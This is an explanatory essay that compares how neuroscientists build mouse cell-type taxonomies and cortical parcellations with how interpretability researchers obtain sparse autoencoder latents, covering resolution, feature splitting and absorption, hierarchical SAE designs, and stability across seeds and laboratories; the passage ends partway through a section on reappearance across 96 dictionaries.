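# Lessons from unstable cell type and brain parcellation taxonomies for interpretability

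## Cell types, cortical areas and network features

Neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types and divide the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into areas. Both classifications reduce a mass of measurements to units that researchers can name, count and look for in other animals or people. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, similarly break a network's internal activity into units, often tens of thousands of them, and attach a short description to each. The units always depend partly on how researchers find them. A different algorithm or threshold gives different units, and for neural networks a different random seed is enough.

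The number of cell types a study finds can depend on how strictly its algorithm separates clusters. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) clustered 2,880 mouse cortical neurons from the Sst group of inhibitory neurons three times, changing only how much two clusters had to differ in gene expression for the algorithm to keep them apart. At the standard setting, some of these neurons formed two types, Sst-Tac1-Tacr3 and Sst-Tac1-Htr1d, named after genes active in the cells. At a stricter setting, the same neurons formed one type. Tasic and colleagues defended the standard setting partly because a stricter one may overlook cell states, which are reversible changes such as those that follow recent activity. That is a reasonable preference about what cell types should represent, but another laboratory could choose differently.

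The neural network case involves a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few learned patterns, called latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. One latent in the first SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its firing well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). The latent matched to it in the second SAE fired on stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The similarity between the two latents' directions was 0.10, where 1 means identical and 0 means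 perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, but only 42% of latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE.

### How researchers obtain a cell type

Anatomists long sorted neurons by their shape under the microscope, and physiologists by how they fired. Recent large classifications start from gene expression. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies gene by gene, describing each cell with a list of thousands of numbers. Tasic and colleagues measured 23,822 cells from two distant regions of the mouse cortex, detected about 9,500 genes in a typical cell, and grouped the cells into 133 transcriptomic types. Their procedure is a good guide to what "type" means in this literature.

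They first kept the genes whose expression varied between cells more than expected from each gene's average level. Since many genes rise and fall together, they then compressed those genes into at most 20 combined dimensions and discarded any dimension that closely tracked the samples' technical quality. A clustering algorithm grouped cells that lay near one another in the compressed space.

Next came the test that decided the opening case. For each cluster and its nearest neighbours, the algorithm listed the genes whose expression differed clearly between the two (more than twofold, among other conditions) and computed a score:

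S = Σ min(20, −log₁₀ p)

The sum runs over the listed genes, and p is the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for testing many genes. Two clusters stayed separate if S exceeded 150 and merged otherwise. Each gene can add at most 20 to S, so no single gene could keep a pair separate, and at least eight had to differ. The stricter setting that joined the two Sst types raised the threshold to 300, which requires at least sixteen differing genes.

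The algorithm repeated these steps inside each surviving cluster until no further split passed the test. Tasic and colleagues ran the procedure 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the cells, recorded how often each pair of cells was put in the same cluster, and built the final clusters from those frequencies. They also removed clusters that looked like artefacts, such as those produced when the equipment reads two cells as one.

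Tasic and colleagues arranged their clusters in a tree by comparing the median expression of 4,020 genes in each cluster. They joined the most similar clusters first, then the most similar groups, up to the broad divisions between neurons and other cells. Finally, they named each cluster after genes that distinguish it, and acknowledged that many other names would have worked. For instance, the type Lamp5-Lhx6 could have been called Lamp5-Nkx2.1, but they chose Lhx6 because every cell in the cluster expresses it.

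Five years later, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to the whole mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They profiled about 7 million cells and sorted the roughly 4 million that passed quality control into 5,322 clusters, nested within three broader levels. The researchers' judgement is easier to see at this scale. They built the upper levels of the tree from one family of genes, transcription factors (which switch other genes on and off), because these separated the groups best across the brain. They then examined the result and moved a small fraction of the clusters within the tree. Each step had a stated reason, so I would not call any of them arbitrary, but a team with other reasons would have produced a different tree.

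### How researchers divide the cortex

A parcellation classifies locations in the brain rather than individual cells. The oldest method uses slices of dead tissue to find where the cortex's layers change in thickness or their cells change in size and packing. Korbinian Brodmann, a German anatomist, looked for these changes in stained sections under a microscope, and in 1909 he published the map whose area numbers neuroscientists still use. He drew his borders by eye, and critics later doubted that another observer would draw the same ones. Researchers now use computerised image analysis for much of the search for borders, but samples remain small because preparing whole brains is slow.

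Brain imaging made it possible to map the brains of many living people. Some of these maps are based on local properties of the tissue, such as the amount of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. Others use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Studies often scan people at rest and correlate the signal over time from each small patch of cortex with the signals from all other patches. These correlations form the patch's connectivity profile.

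An analyst can then use boundary mapping or clustering. Boundary mapping compares neighbouring patches and draws a border where the profile changes abruptly. Clustering groups patches with similar profiles, wherever they lie. The two methods can give different results on the same data. Boundary mapping keeps two distant patches with matching profiles as separate areas, while clustering may put them in a single unit, which researchers usually call a network rather than an area. Most parcellations assign every location to exactly one parcel.

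### Why single network neurons are poor units

An artificial neural network processes its input layer by layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, which together form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Unlike a neuroscientist, an interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly.

Many neurons respond to things that have no evident connection, which makes the individual neuron an awkward unit of analysis, even though it is the obvious one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean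 text.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, a particular combination of many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few occur in any one input. On this account, a polysemantic neuron takes part in several unrelated directions.

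Superposition is a hypothesis, and it cannot fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained this with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, which each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

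### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If features are directions and few are active at once, it should be possible to recover them by looking for a large set of directions that rebuilds the activations a few at a time. This is an old problem in signal processing, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the SAE to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE consists of two equations:

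z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector, a list of d numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc turn it into F numbers, where F is the size of the dictionary and is usually much larger than d. The function σ sets most of these to zero and leaves none negative. The result, z, holds the activation strength of each latent. In the second equation, each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent, so multiplying W_dec by z adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. Adding the offset b_dec gives ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of h.

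Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce a loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the true activations and the reconstruction. R(z) is a penalty that grows as the latents become more active, and α sets the penalty's weight. In the classic design, R(z) is the sum of the strengths in z. Training could lower this penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, so the standard method fixes every direction at length one. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used a k of 64 and a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

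When there are more directions than dimensions, there are usually endless ways to add them up to the same h, and the sparsity requirement selects the combinations that use few directions. It does not guarantee a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence they found to the many local minima of the loss, because training settles in different minima from different starting points.

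Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description, much as a biologist names a cluster after its marker genes. The training loss depends on neither this description nor what later layers of the network do with the activations, so Bricken and colleagues could use those downstream effects as a separate check.

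### Latents and features

So far, this report has used "feature" for something the network represents and "latent" for something an SAE has learned. The literature uses "feature" much less consistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" and defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for any subspace of a representation and leave the question of whether a given subspace means anything to further evidence. Bricken and colleagues use it both for the basic meaningful directions they hope to find and for the 4,096 latents that one of their SAEs learned.

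The Supreme Court latent shows why latents should be distinguished from features. If latents were features, whether Pythia had a feature for country names in citations would depend on which SAE one used, even though Pythia itself did not change. The missing latent is a fact about the second SAE. It leaves open whether Pythia represents such citations as a unit, or whether the second SAE covered the same activity with several other latents. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise ask whether the direction has gone or the SAE has described the same region of activation space with different directions. A latent with a convincing description is therefore a candidate for a feature. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that an SAE's output describes a set of directions but does not establish that the set is unique.

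### An argument by analogy

Cell types are a better comparison for features than cells are, although the review that defines features as fundamental units likens them to the cells of an organism. A biologist can see a cell before anyone has classified it, whereas cell types and latents are both results of an analysis and depend on choices about resolution, algorithm and data. Neuroscientists have argued about such choices for more than a century, and interpretability researchers have good reason to look at what they learned.

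Still, this is an argument by analogy, and similar symptoms can have different causes. In the two opening cases, the Sst types merged because someone moved a threshold, while the Supreme Court latent disappeared even though every setting stayed the same. The first is a matter of resolution and the second of stability, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. The methods also differ, since clustering puts each cell in one type, while an SAE writes each activation as a sum of several directions. A lesson about cell types or cortical areas applies to latents only if whatever produced it in the brain data is also present in the network, which has to be checked for each lesson.

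## How many units a classification contains

Resolution is how finely a classification divides its subject. In nested refinement, every unit of the finer classification lies inside a single coarse unit, as counties lie inside states. In crossing, some fine units contain parts of two or more coarse units. The two Sst types in the opening case nest, since the stricter threshold only joined them.

One researcher can count 50 units and another 130 without contradiction if their classifications nest, meaning that the second only subdivides the units of the first. If some of the finer units instead straddle the borders between coarse ones, the researchers disagree about where the borders lie, and a finding about a coarse unit may not translate into any finding about the fine ones.

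### From 49 cell types to 5,322

In 2016, Bosiljka Tasic's group at the Allen Institute for Brain Science counted 49 cell types in the mouse visual cortex. Two years later, Tasic and colleagues counted 133 (61 inhibitory, 56 excitatory and 16 non-neuronal) after sequencing many more cells and adding a second region, a motor area near the front of the brain. The count could therefore have risen because they included a new region or because they divided the cells in the visual cortex more finely.

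Adding a second region explains only part of the increase. It was bound to add excitatory types, since all but five of them occur in only one of the two regions, and the best-matched pairs across regions differ in a median of 78 genes, far more than the eight the algorithm requires. But nearly all inhibitory types occur in both regions, and inhibitory cells of the same type differ between regions in a median of only two genes. The 61 inhibitory types alone still outnumber all the types on the 2016 list, so most of the increase among them must come from finer division or from rare types that the smaller sample missed. Tasic and colleagues found that the new types correspond well to the old ones. For instance, several types within the Lamp5 group replaced the earlier Ndnf types.

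Resolution can also change a conclusion about the brain. Both regions shared all but two inhibitory types, and the stricter threshold would merge one of those two, Sst-Tac1-Tacr3, with a shared type, leaving only one exception.

Where the cells come from matters more than how many there are. Tasic and colleagues repeated their analysis on subsets of their cells and could recover most clusters with far fewer cells than they had collected. But they sampled only two regions, at opposite ends of the cortex. According to *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*, denser sampling of the areas between them reveals a gradient-like transition between cell-type profiles. Some excitatory types may look separate partly because the 2018 study took no cells from the cortex in between.

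For the whole mouse brain, Yao and colleagues grouped their 5,322 clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. The number of genes detected in each cell limits how finely types can be distinguished. Some neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain rarely survive the procedure that separates cells, so the team also sequenced isolated cell nuclei to fill the gaps. The nuclei data contained fewer cells and fewer detected genes per cell, so the team could distinguish fewer types with it. They added only the clusters missing from the original data, along with neighbouring clusters, because adding the full set could have blurred distinctions they had already made.

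Yao and colleagues mostly used the 2018 rule for deciding when to stop splitting clusters. They made exceptions after comparing their clusters with a second dataset that recorded each cell's position in the brain. Some clusters of hindbrain neurons and of astrocytes, a kind of supporting cell, were too coarse, with spatial differences or other variation inside them. For these, they lowered the threshold from 150 to 80, which five genes can exceed, and the number of clusters from whole cells rose from 5,200 to 5,291. They had independent evidence for the change, but the total of 5,322 now includes clusters split by different thresholds, so two groups of cells that count as separate in the hindbrain might have counted as one in the cortex.

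The number of clusters still depends partly on the tissue. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters, even though Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex and related structures. If the number depended only on sampling effort, the cortex should have had the most.

Confidence in the classification is lower at its finest level, the cluster. When Yao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the cells at a time and assigned them to types using the rest, the median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters. They accept that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* describes another atlas of the whole mouse brain, which used different methods and reported 308 clusters. That is close to the 338 subclasses of Yao and colleagues, but similar totals do not show that the units match.

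Yao and colleagues built the upper levels of this taxonomy by grouping clusters, so its four levels nest and each cluster has exactly one supertype. This nesting is not evidence that the biology forms a tree, and Yao and colleagues say that a tree cannot fully capture the relationships between their types. They also sorted the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" of related cells, but left these out of the hierarchy because some of them overlap.

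### Cortical maps of different sizes

Counts of human cortical areas differ too. Brodmann's numbering runs to 52, with some numbers missing from his human map. The Human Connectome Project's map, which combined several kinds of brain imaging, has 180 areas in each hemisphere. Brodmann and the project's researchers each presented their total as a finding.

Alexander Schaefer and colleagues instead let users choose the number of parcels. Their parcellation, published in 2018, comes in sizes from 100 to 1,000 parcels across both hemispheres. Some researchers choose the size whose parcels replicate most reliably in new data. Schaefer and colleagues fitted each size separately, so a parcel in the 400-parcel map need not fit inside one parcel of the 200-parcel map. In this respect, the series resembles a set of SAEs of different sizes more than the mouse taxonomy.

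### Feature splitting

When an SAE's dictionary grows, one latent can split into several more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover everything the single latent had, which makes this split a nested refinement.

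The split between letters and digits also matched a difference in the model's predictions. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and two digits in a row usually form one token. The token after a single-digit token is therefore unlikely to start with a digit, and the digit latent lowered the probability of digits. Someone inspecting only the text would probably not have thought of this split.

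Bricken and colleagues also traced latents for mathematics and physics writing through the three dictionaries. They found a structure "more complex than a tree", in which latents in one dictionary both split and merged to form those in the next. They linked two latents when a measure of how similarly the two fire exceeded about 0.4, a value they chose partly to keep the diagram readable. A different cutoff would have changed how tangled the structure looked.

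Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries represent roughly the same content with less specific features. If so, the choice of size would matter little, because a small dictionary would summarise a large one.

### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the broader hope that SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

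An SAE's output is a sum over its active latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. If the error falls, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

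There are too many combinations to test, so Leask and colleagues instead compared each latent's direction with the nearest direction in the smaller SAE and classed the latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. In their second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel relative to the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

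Different training runs could also produce latents without counterparts, but when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cutoff. Most of the new latents here therefore seem to come from the difference in size. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, so this result may not hold for other models. Leask and colleagues also had to lower the cutoff to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

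Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This is evidence against the idea that a small dictionary summarises a large one, because the larger one represents some things that the smaller one lacks even in coarse form. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304 and was still falling at the largest size, so the experiment does not show whether every dictionary is incomplete or whether a large enough one would leave no novel latents to find.

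Novel and reconstruction latents roughly match the two ways in which the count of mouse cell types rose. Novel latents capture information that the smaller SAE missed, while reconstruction latents mostly redescribe what it already captured, using fewer active latents at once. But some reconstruction latents closely resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents and don't fit within any single one of them. This led Leask and colleagues to ask whether large dictionaries contain combinations of smaller dictionaries' latents.

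### Breaking latents into parts

A sparsity penalty pushes an SAE towards learning combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each pairing, describes it with one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description but doesn't show that colour and shape are separate.

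Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and described each of 49,152 directions with an average of about four meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

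As a check, a language model read descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and picked that latent's description out of five correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small ordinary SAE closely enough that replacing their directions with the small SAE's did little damage.

These results show that many latents in a large dictionary are not atomic, at least as directions, since one can approximate them by adding up a few directions that are more general. They don't show whether the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Its meta-latents also come from a dictionary of a chosen size trained for sparsity, so we have no more reason to call them atomic than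 we had for the latents they explain.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of units that is both complete and atomic, because small dictionaries miss some units and larger ones add composite units along with the missing ones. Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large SAEs, so this is a well-supported expectation rather than a proof. It still considerably weakens the conjecture that an idealised set exists.

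### Feature absorption

Large dictionaries can also damage the general latents they keep. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on words starting with S. It identifies them fairly well (F1 score 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but does not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead and supplies the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption".

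Training favours it because it lowers the penalty on latent strengths. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "short" then contains p + c. Two separate latents rebuild p + c with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along (p + c)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The general "starts with S" latent must then stay off for this word, or the reconstruction would contain p twice.

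Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. In Gemma, switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. If they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off had almost no effect.

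Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where one absorbing latent clearly dominates. But it covers only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. They worry that a latent that seems to track bias or deception could have similar gaps.

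Absorption has no close counterpart among cell types. The Lamp5 subclass consists of all the cells in its types, so it cannot lose cells to one of them. An SAE does not require a general latent to be active whenever a more specific one is. Either can represent the same activity, so a finer dictionary can change what a coarse latent means while the latent still appears to fit the same description.

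Units can merge in the other direction too, when several specific features collapse into one latent for the whole family. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also calls this absorption and derives when it pays. Suppose k related features are active at once. Each consists of a shared family direction plus a remainder of its own, of size α, and each active latent costs a penalty λ. One latent per feature rebuilds everything and costs λk. A single family latent costs λ and, if the remainders are perpendicular, leaves an error of α²k. Merging is cheaper when

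λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With two active features the boundary is 2α², and with many it approaches α². Like the gene score of 150 in the mouse taxonomies, this formula sets how different two units must be to remain separate. Zhang tested a consequence of the formula in SAEs for Pythia 160M, using families of related words from the dictionary database WordNet. In families held back for the test, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Randomly assembled families did not show this effect.

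### Dictionaries with levels

A taxonomy avoids the choice of a single resolution by offering several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, brought a similar idea to SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the smaller ones. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, these had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Apart from a term that keeps latents from falling out of use, the loss is

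L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over the five sizes. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation for "short" without help from a later latent for that word. The general latent for S therefore has to fire, and the later latent needs to add only what is missing.

The Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced absorption. With 40 latents active on average, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design, and one latent captured each first letter where the standard design needed about three. The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE's latent for female words stopped activating on "Lily" when the dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 latents,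 because a specialised latent activated instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also learned a specific latent for "Lily", but its general latent still activated on the name.

However, what nests in a Matryoshka SAE is the dictionaries. The larger dictionary contains the smaller one, but nothing assigns a particular latent to a parent, as each mouse cluster has its supertype. Nor does the design ensure that the same general latents return in another training run, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Researchers have to look for parents after training, usually by checking how often a candidate parent fires when the child does:

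coverage = (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where the child fires)

A coverage value near 1 suggests a parent and child, but Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that it can mislead. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the coverage test, its children included two more specific time latents and a third latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The third qualified because the time latent was weakly active on those political words and the test counts any activity. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on 20% of tokens and so qualified as a parent of many unrelated latents.

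Some newer SAE designs build in the relation between parent and child latents. In the hierarchical SAE of *Digging Deeper* (2026), each top-level latent has its own small dictionary, whose latents can contribute only while the parent is active. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE imposes the same condition and reassigns unused children to other parents during training. Coverage in these designs is perfect by construction, as nesting is in the mouse taxonomy, so it is not evidence that parent and child belong together.

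Cao and colleagues therefore added a requirement about meaning. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction that best detects the child's concept, and accepted a pair only if both the parent and the child were among the five latents closest to that direction. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs produced substantially more acceptable pairs than Matryoshka SAEs. The test favors the Tree SAE, because its training loss pushes parents and children towards passing it. But children with the same parent also covered mostly separate cases, firing together less than 3% of the time.

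Synthetic data allow a stricter check because the researcher knows the true hierarchy. On a small tree of 20 features, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children almost perfectly, while a standard SAE showed absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result for SAEs on other synthetic data with parents and children, although sparse coding could in principle recover such features. In real models, the levels nest only partly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still fail the test of meaning and the rigid structure leaves many latents that never fire.

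## Whether the same units return when the analysis is repeated

Stability is the extent to which the same units return when researchers repeat an analysis. A repeat keeps the resolution setting fixed and changes something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the sample of cells or the laboratory. A new laboratory is a more demanding test than a new seed, which tests only the algorithm, because it also varies the tissue handling, the equipment and the choice of animals. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between repeats.

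### Measures of agreement

Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, so the labels from two runs can't be compared directly. The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of cells instead. Suppose method A sorts six cells into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, while method B sorts them into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Six cells form 15 pairs. A puts six pairs together and B puts three together, but only (1,2) and (5,6) are together in both. Eight other pairs are apart in both, so the methods agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, before the index adjusts for agreement expected by chance.

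Much of that agreement comes cheaply, because any fine clustering keeps most pairs apart. If the clusters kept their sizes but received their cells at random, one would expect 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs to be together in both. The index takes the excess over this number and divides it by the largest excess possible, using the average of 6 and 3 as the maximum:

ARI = (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) ≈ 0.24

The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement. It also falls when one run divides the data more finely than the other. If B had produced {1,2}, {3}, {4,5} and {6}, each of its clusters would lie entirely inside one of A's, yet the index would be only 0.375. A low value is clear evidence of instability only when both runs return about the same number of clusters.

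To compare a single unit, such as one cortical parcel, across two analyses, researchers often use the Dice overlap, which is twice the size of the shared part divided by the sum of the two sizes. The clusters {1,2,3} and {1,2} have a Dice overlap of 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8. The same shift lowers the Dice overlap more for a small unit than for a large one. If a parcel 20 mm wide shifts sideways by 2 mm, its overlap with the original is 0.9, but for a parcel 10 mm wide it is 0.8. Fine parcellations can therefore look less stable than coarse ones even when their borders are equally precise.

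Latents need another measure because they are directions, and many are active at once. Researchers pair each latent with a counterpart in the other dictionary and compute the cosine similarity of the two directions, usually counting 0.7 or more as a match. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never reach that value, so a match is far better than chance. It does not mean that the latents are the same, because at 0.7 the directions are about 46 degrees apart and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

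### Cell types in other samples and laboratories

As part of their method, Tasic and colleagues clustered the cells 100 times, each time using a random 80% of them. The co-clustering frequency of a pair of cells is the number of runs that put both in one cluster divided by the number of runs that included both (about 64 of the 100). A frequency near 0 or 1 means the result for that pair hardly depends on which other cells were sampled. An intermediate frequency suggests that the cells lie near a border between clusters, or that they belong to clusters that only some runs separate.

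This is a mild test because the samples overlap heavily and all the cells went through the same procedure in the same laboratory. If that procedure altered gene expression in some cells, the alteration would appear in all 100 runs.

In 2018, Megan Crow and colleagues published MetaNeighbor, a method for testing whether cell types replicate across laboratories. It takes the labels each laboratory gave its own cells and hides those in one dataset. It then correlates the expression of a chosen set of genes between every pair of cells, using ranks rather than raw counts because laboratories measure on different scales. Each unlabelled cell's score for a type is the share of its total similarity that comes from labelled cells of that type. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a random cell of the type scores higher than a random cell of another type, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect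 separation.

Crow and colleagues found that the broad division between excitatory and inhibitory neurons replicated well across datasets from different laboratories. Of 45 finer subtypes of inhibitory neurons, 24 showed evidence of replication. Within a single project, the whole-brain atlas of Yao and colleagues, held-out cells were also harder to assign to clusters than to the broader subclasses. The drop from broad to fine categories is much steeper between laboratories, as one would expect, since that is a harder test.

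The other 21 subtypes may still exist. A laboratory that sampled few cells of a rare subtype, or took its tissue from elsewhere, could miss it. High scores also need careful interpretation, because an AUROC depends on which cells are compared. An inhibitory subtype is much easier to distinguish from a mixture of excitatory neurons and supporting cells than from the subtypes most closely related to it.

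### Choosing the number of brain networks by stability

Stability can also help researchers choose how many units to look for. B. T. Thomas Yeo and colleagues used it this way in 2011 with resting brain scans of 1,000 people. They clustered cortical locations by connectivity profile, using an algorithm that had to be given the number of networks. For each candidate number, they clustered part of the data, used the result to predict the network of each remaining location, and compared the predictions with a separate clustering of those locations. Disagreement tended to rise with the number of networks but dipped at some values. They focused on two of these, 7 and 17.

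They then checked the maps by splitting the participants into two groups of 500 and clustering each group separately. About 97% of cortical locations fell in the same network in both groups, for both the 7-network and 17-network maps. This is strong evidence that the map of the average brain is repeatable, but much weaker evidence about any one person's map, because averaging over 500 people removes most individual differences before the clustering starts.

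The choice of 7 and 17 networks is also weaker evidence about the brain than the 97% might suggest. Several dips mean that several resolutions are repeatable, so stability narrowed the options but did not identify a single best one. Stability alone would favour the coarsest answer, because an algorithm that puts every location in one network gives the same result every time.

### Latents from different seeds

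Researchers who repeat an SAE analysis usually change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose use a strict test for whether two SAEs share a latent. They pair the SAEs' latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test gave the 42% for Pythia 160M. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

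The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained. SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap.

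These effects help explain the much higher figure of 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and the classic design rather than TopK. Their own GPT-2 SAEs also overlapped more when trained with the classic design. Another group found TopK more consistent, so the ranking may depend on other training details, such as how many latents stop activating.

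### Reappearance across 96 dictionaries

A pairwise comparison gives one number for a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each latent, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with different seeds but the same data in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents:

p = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

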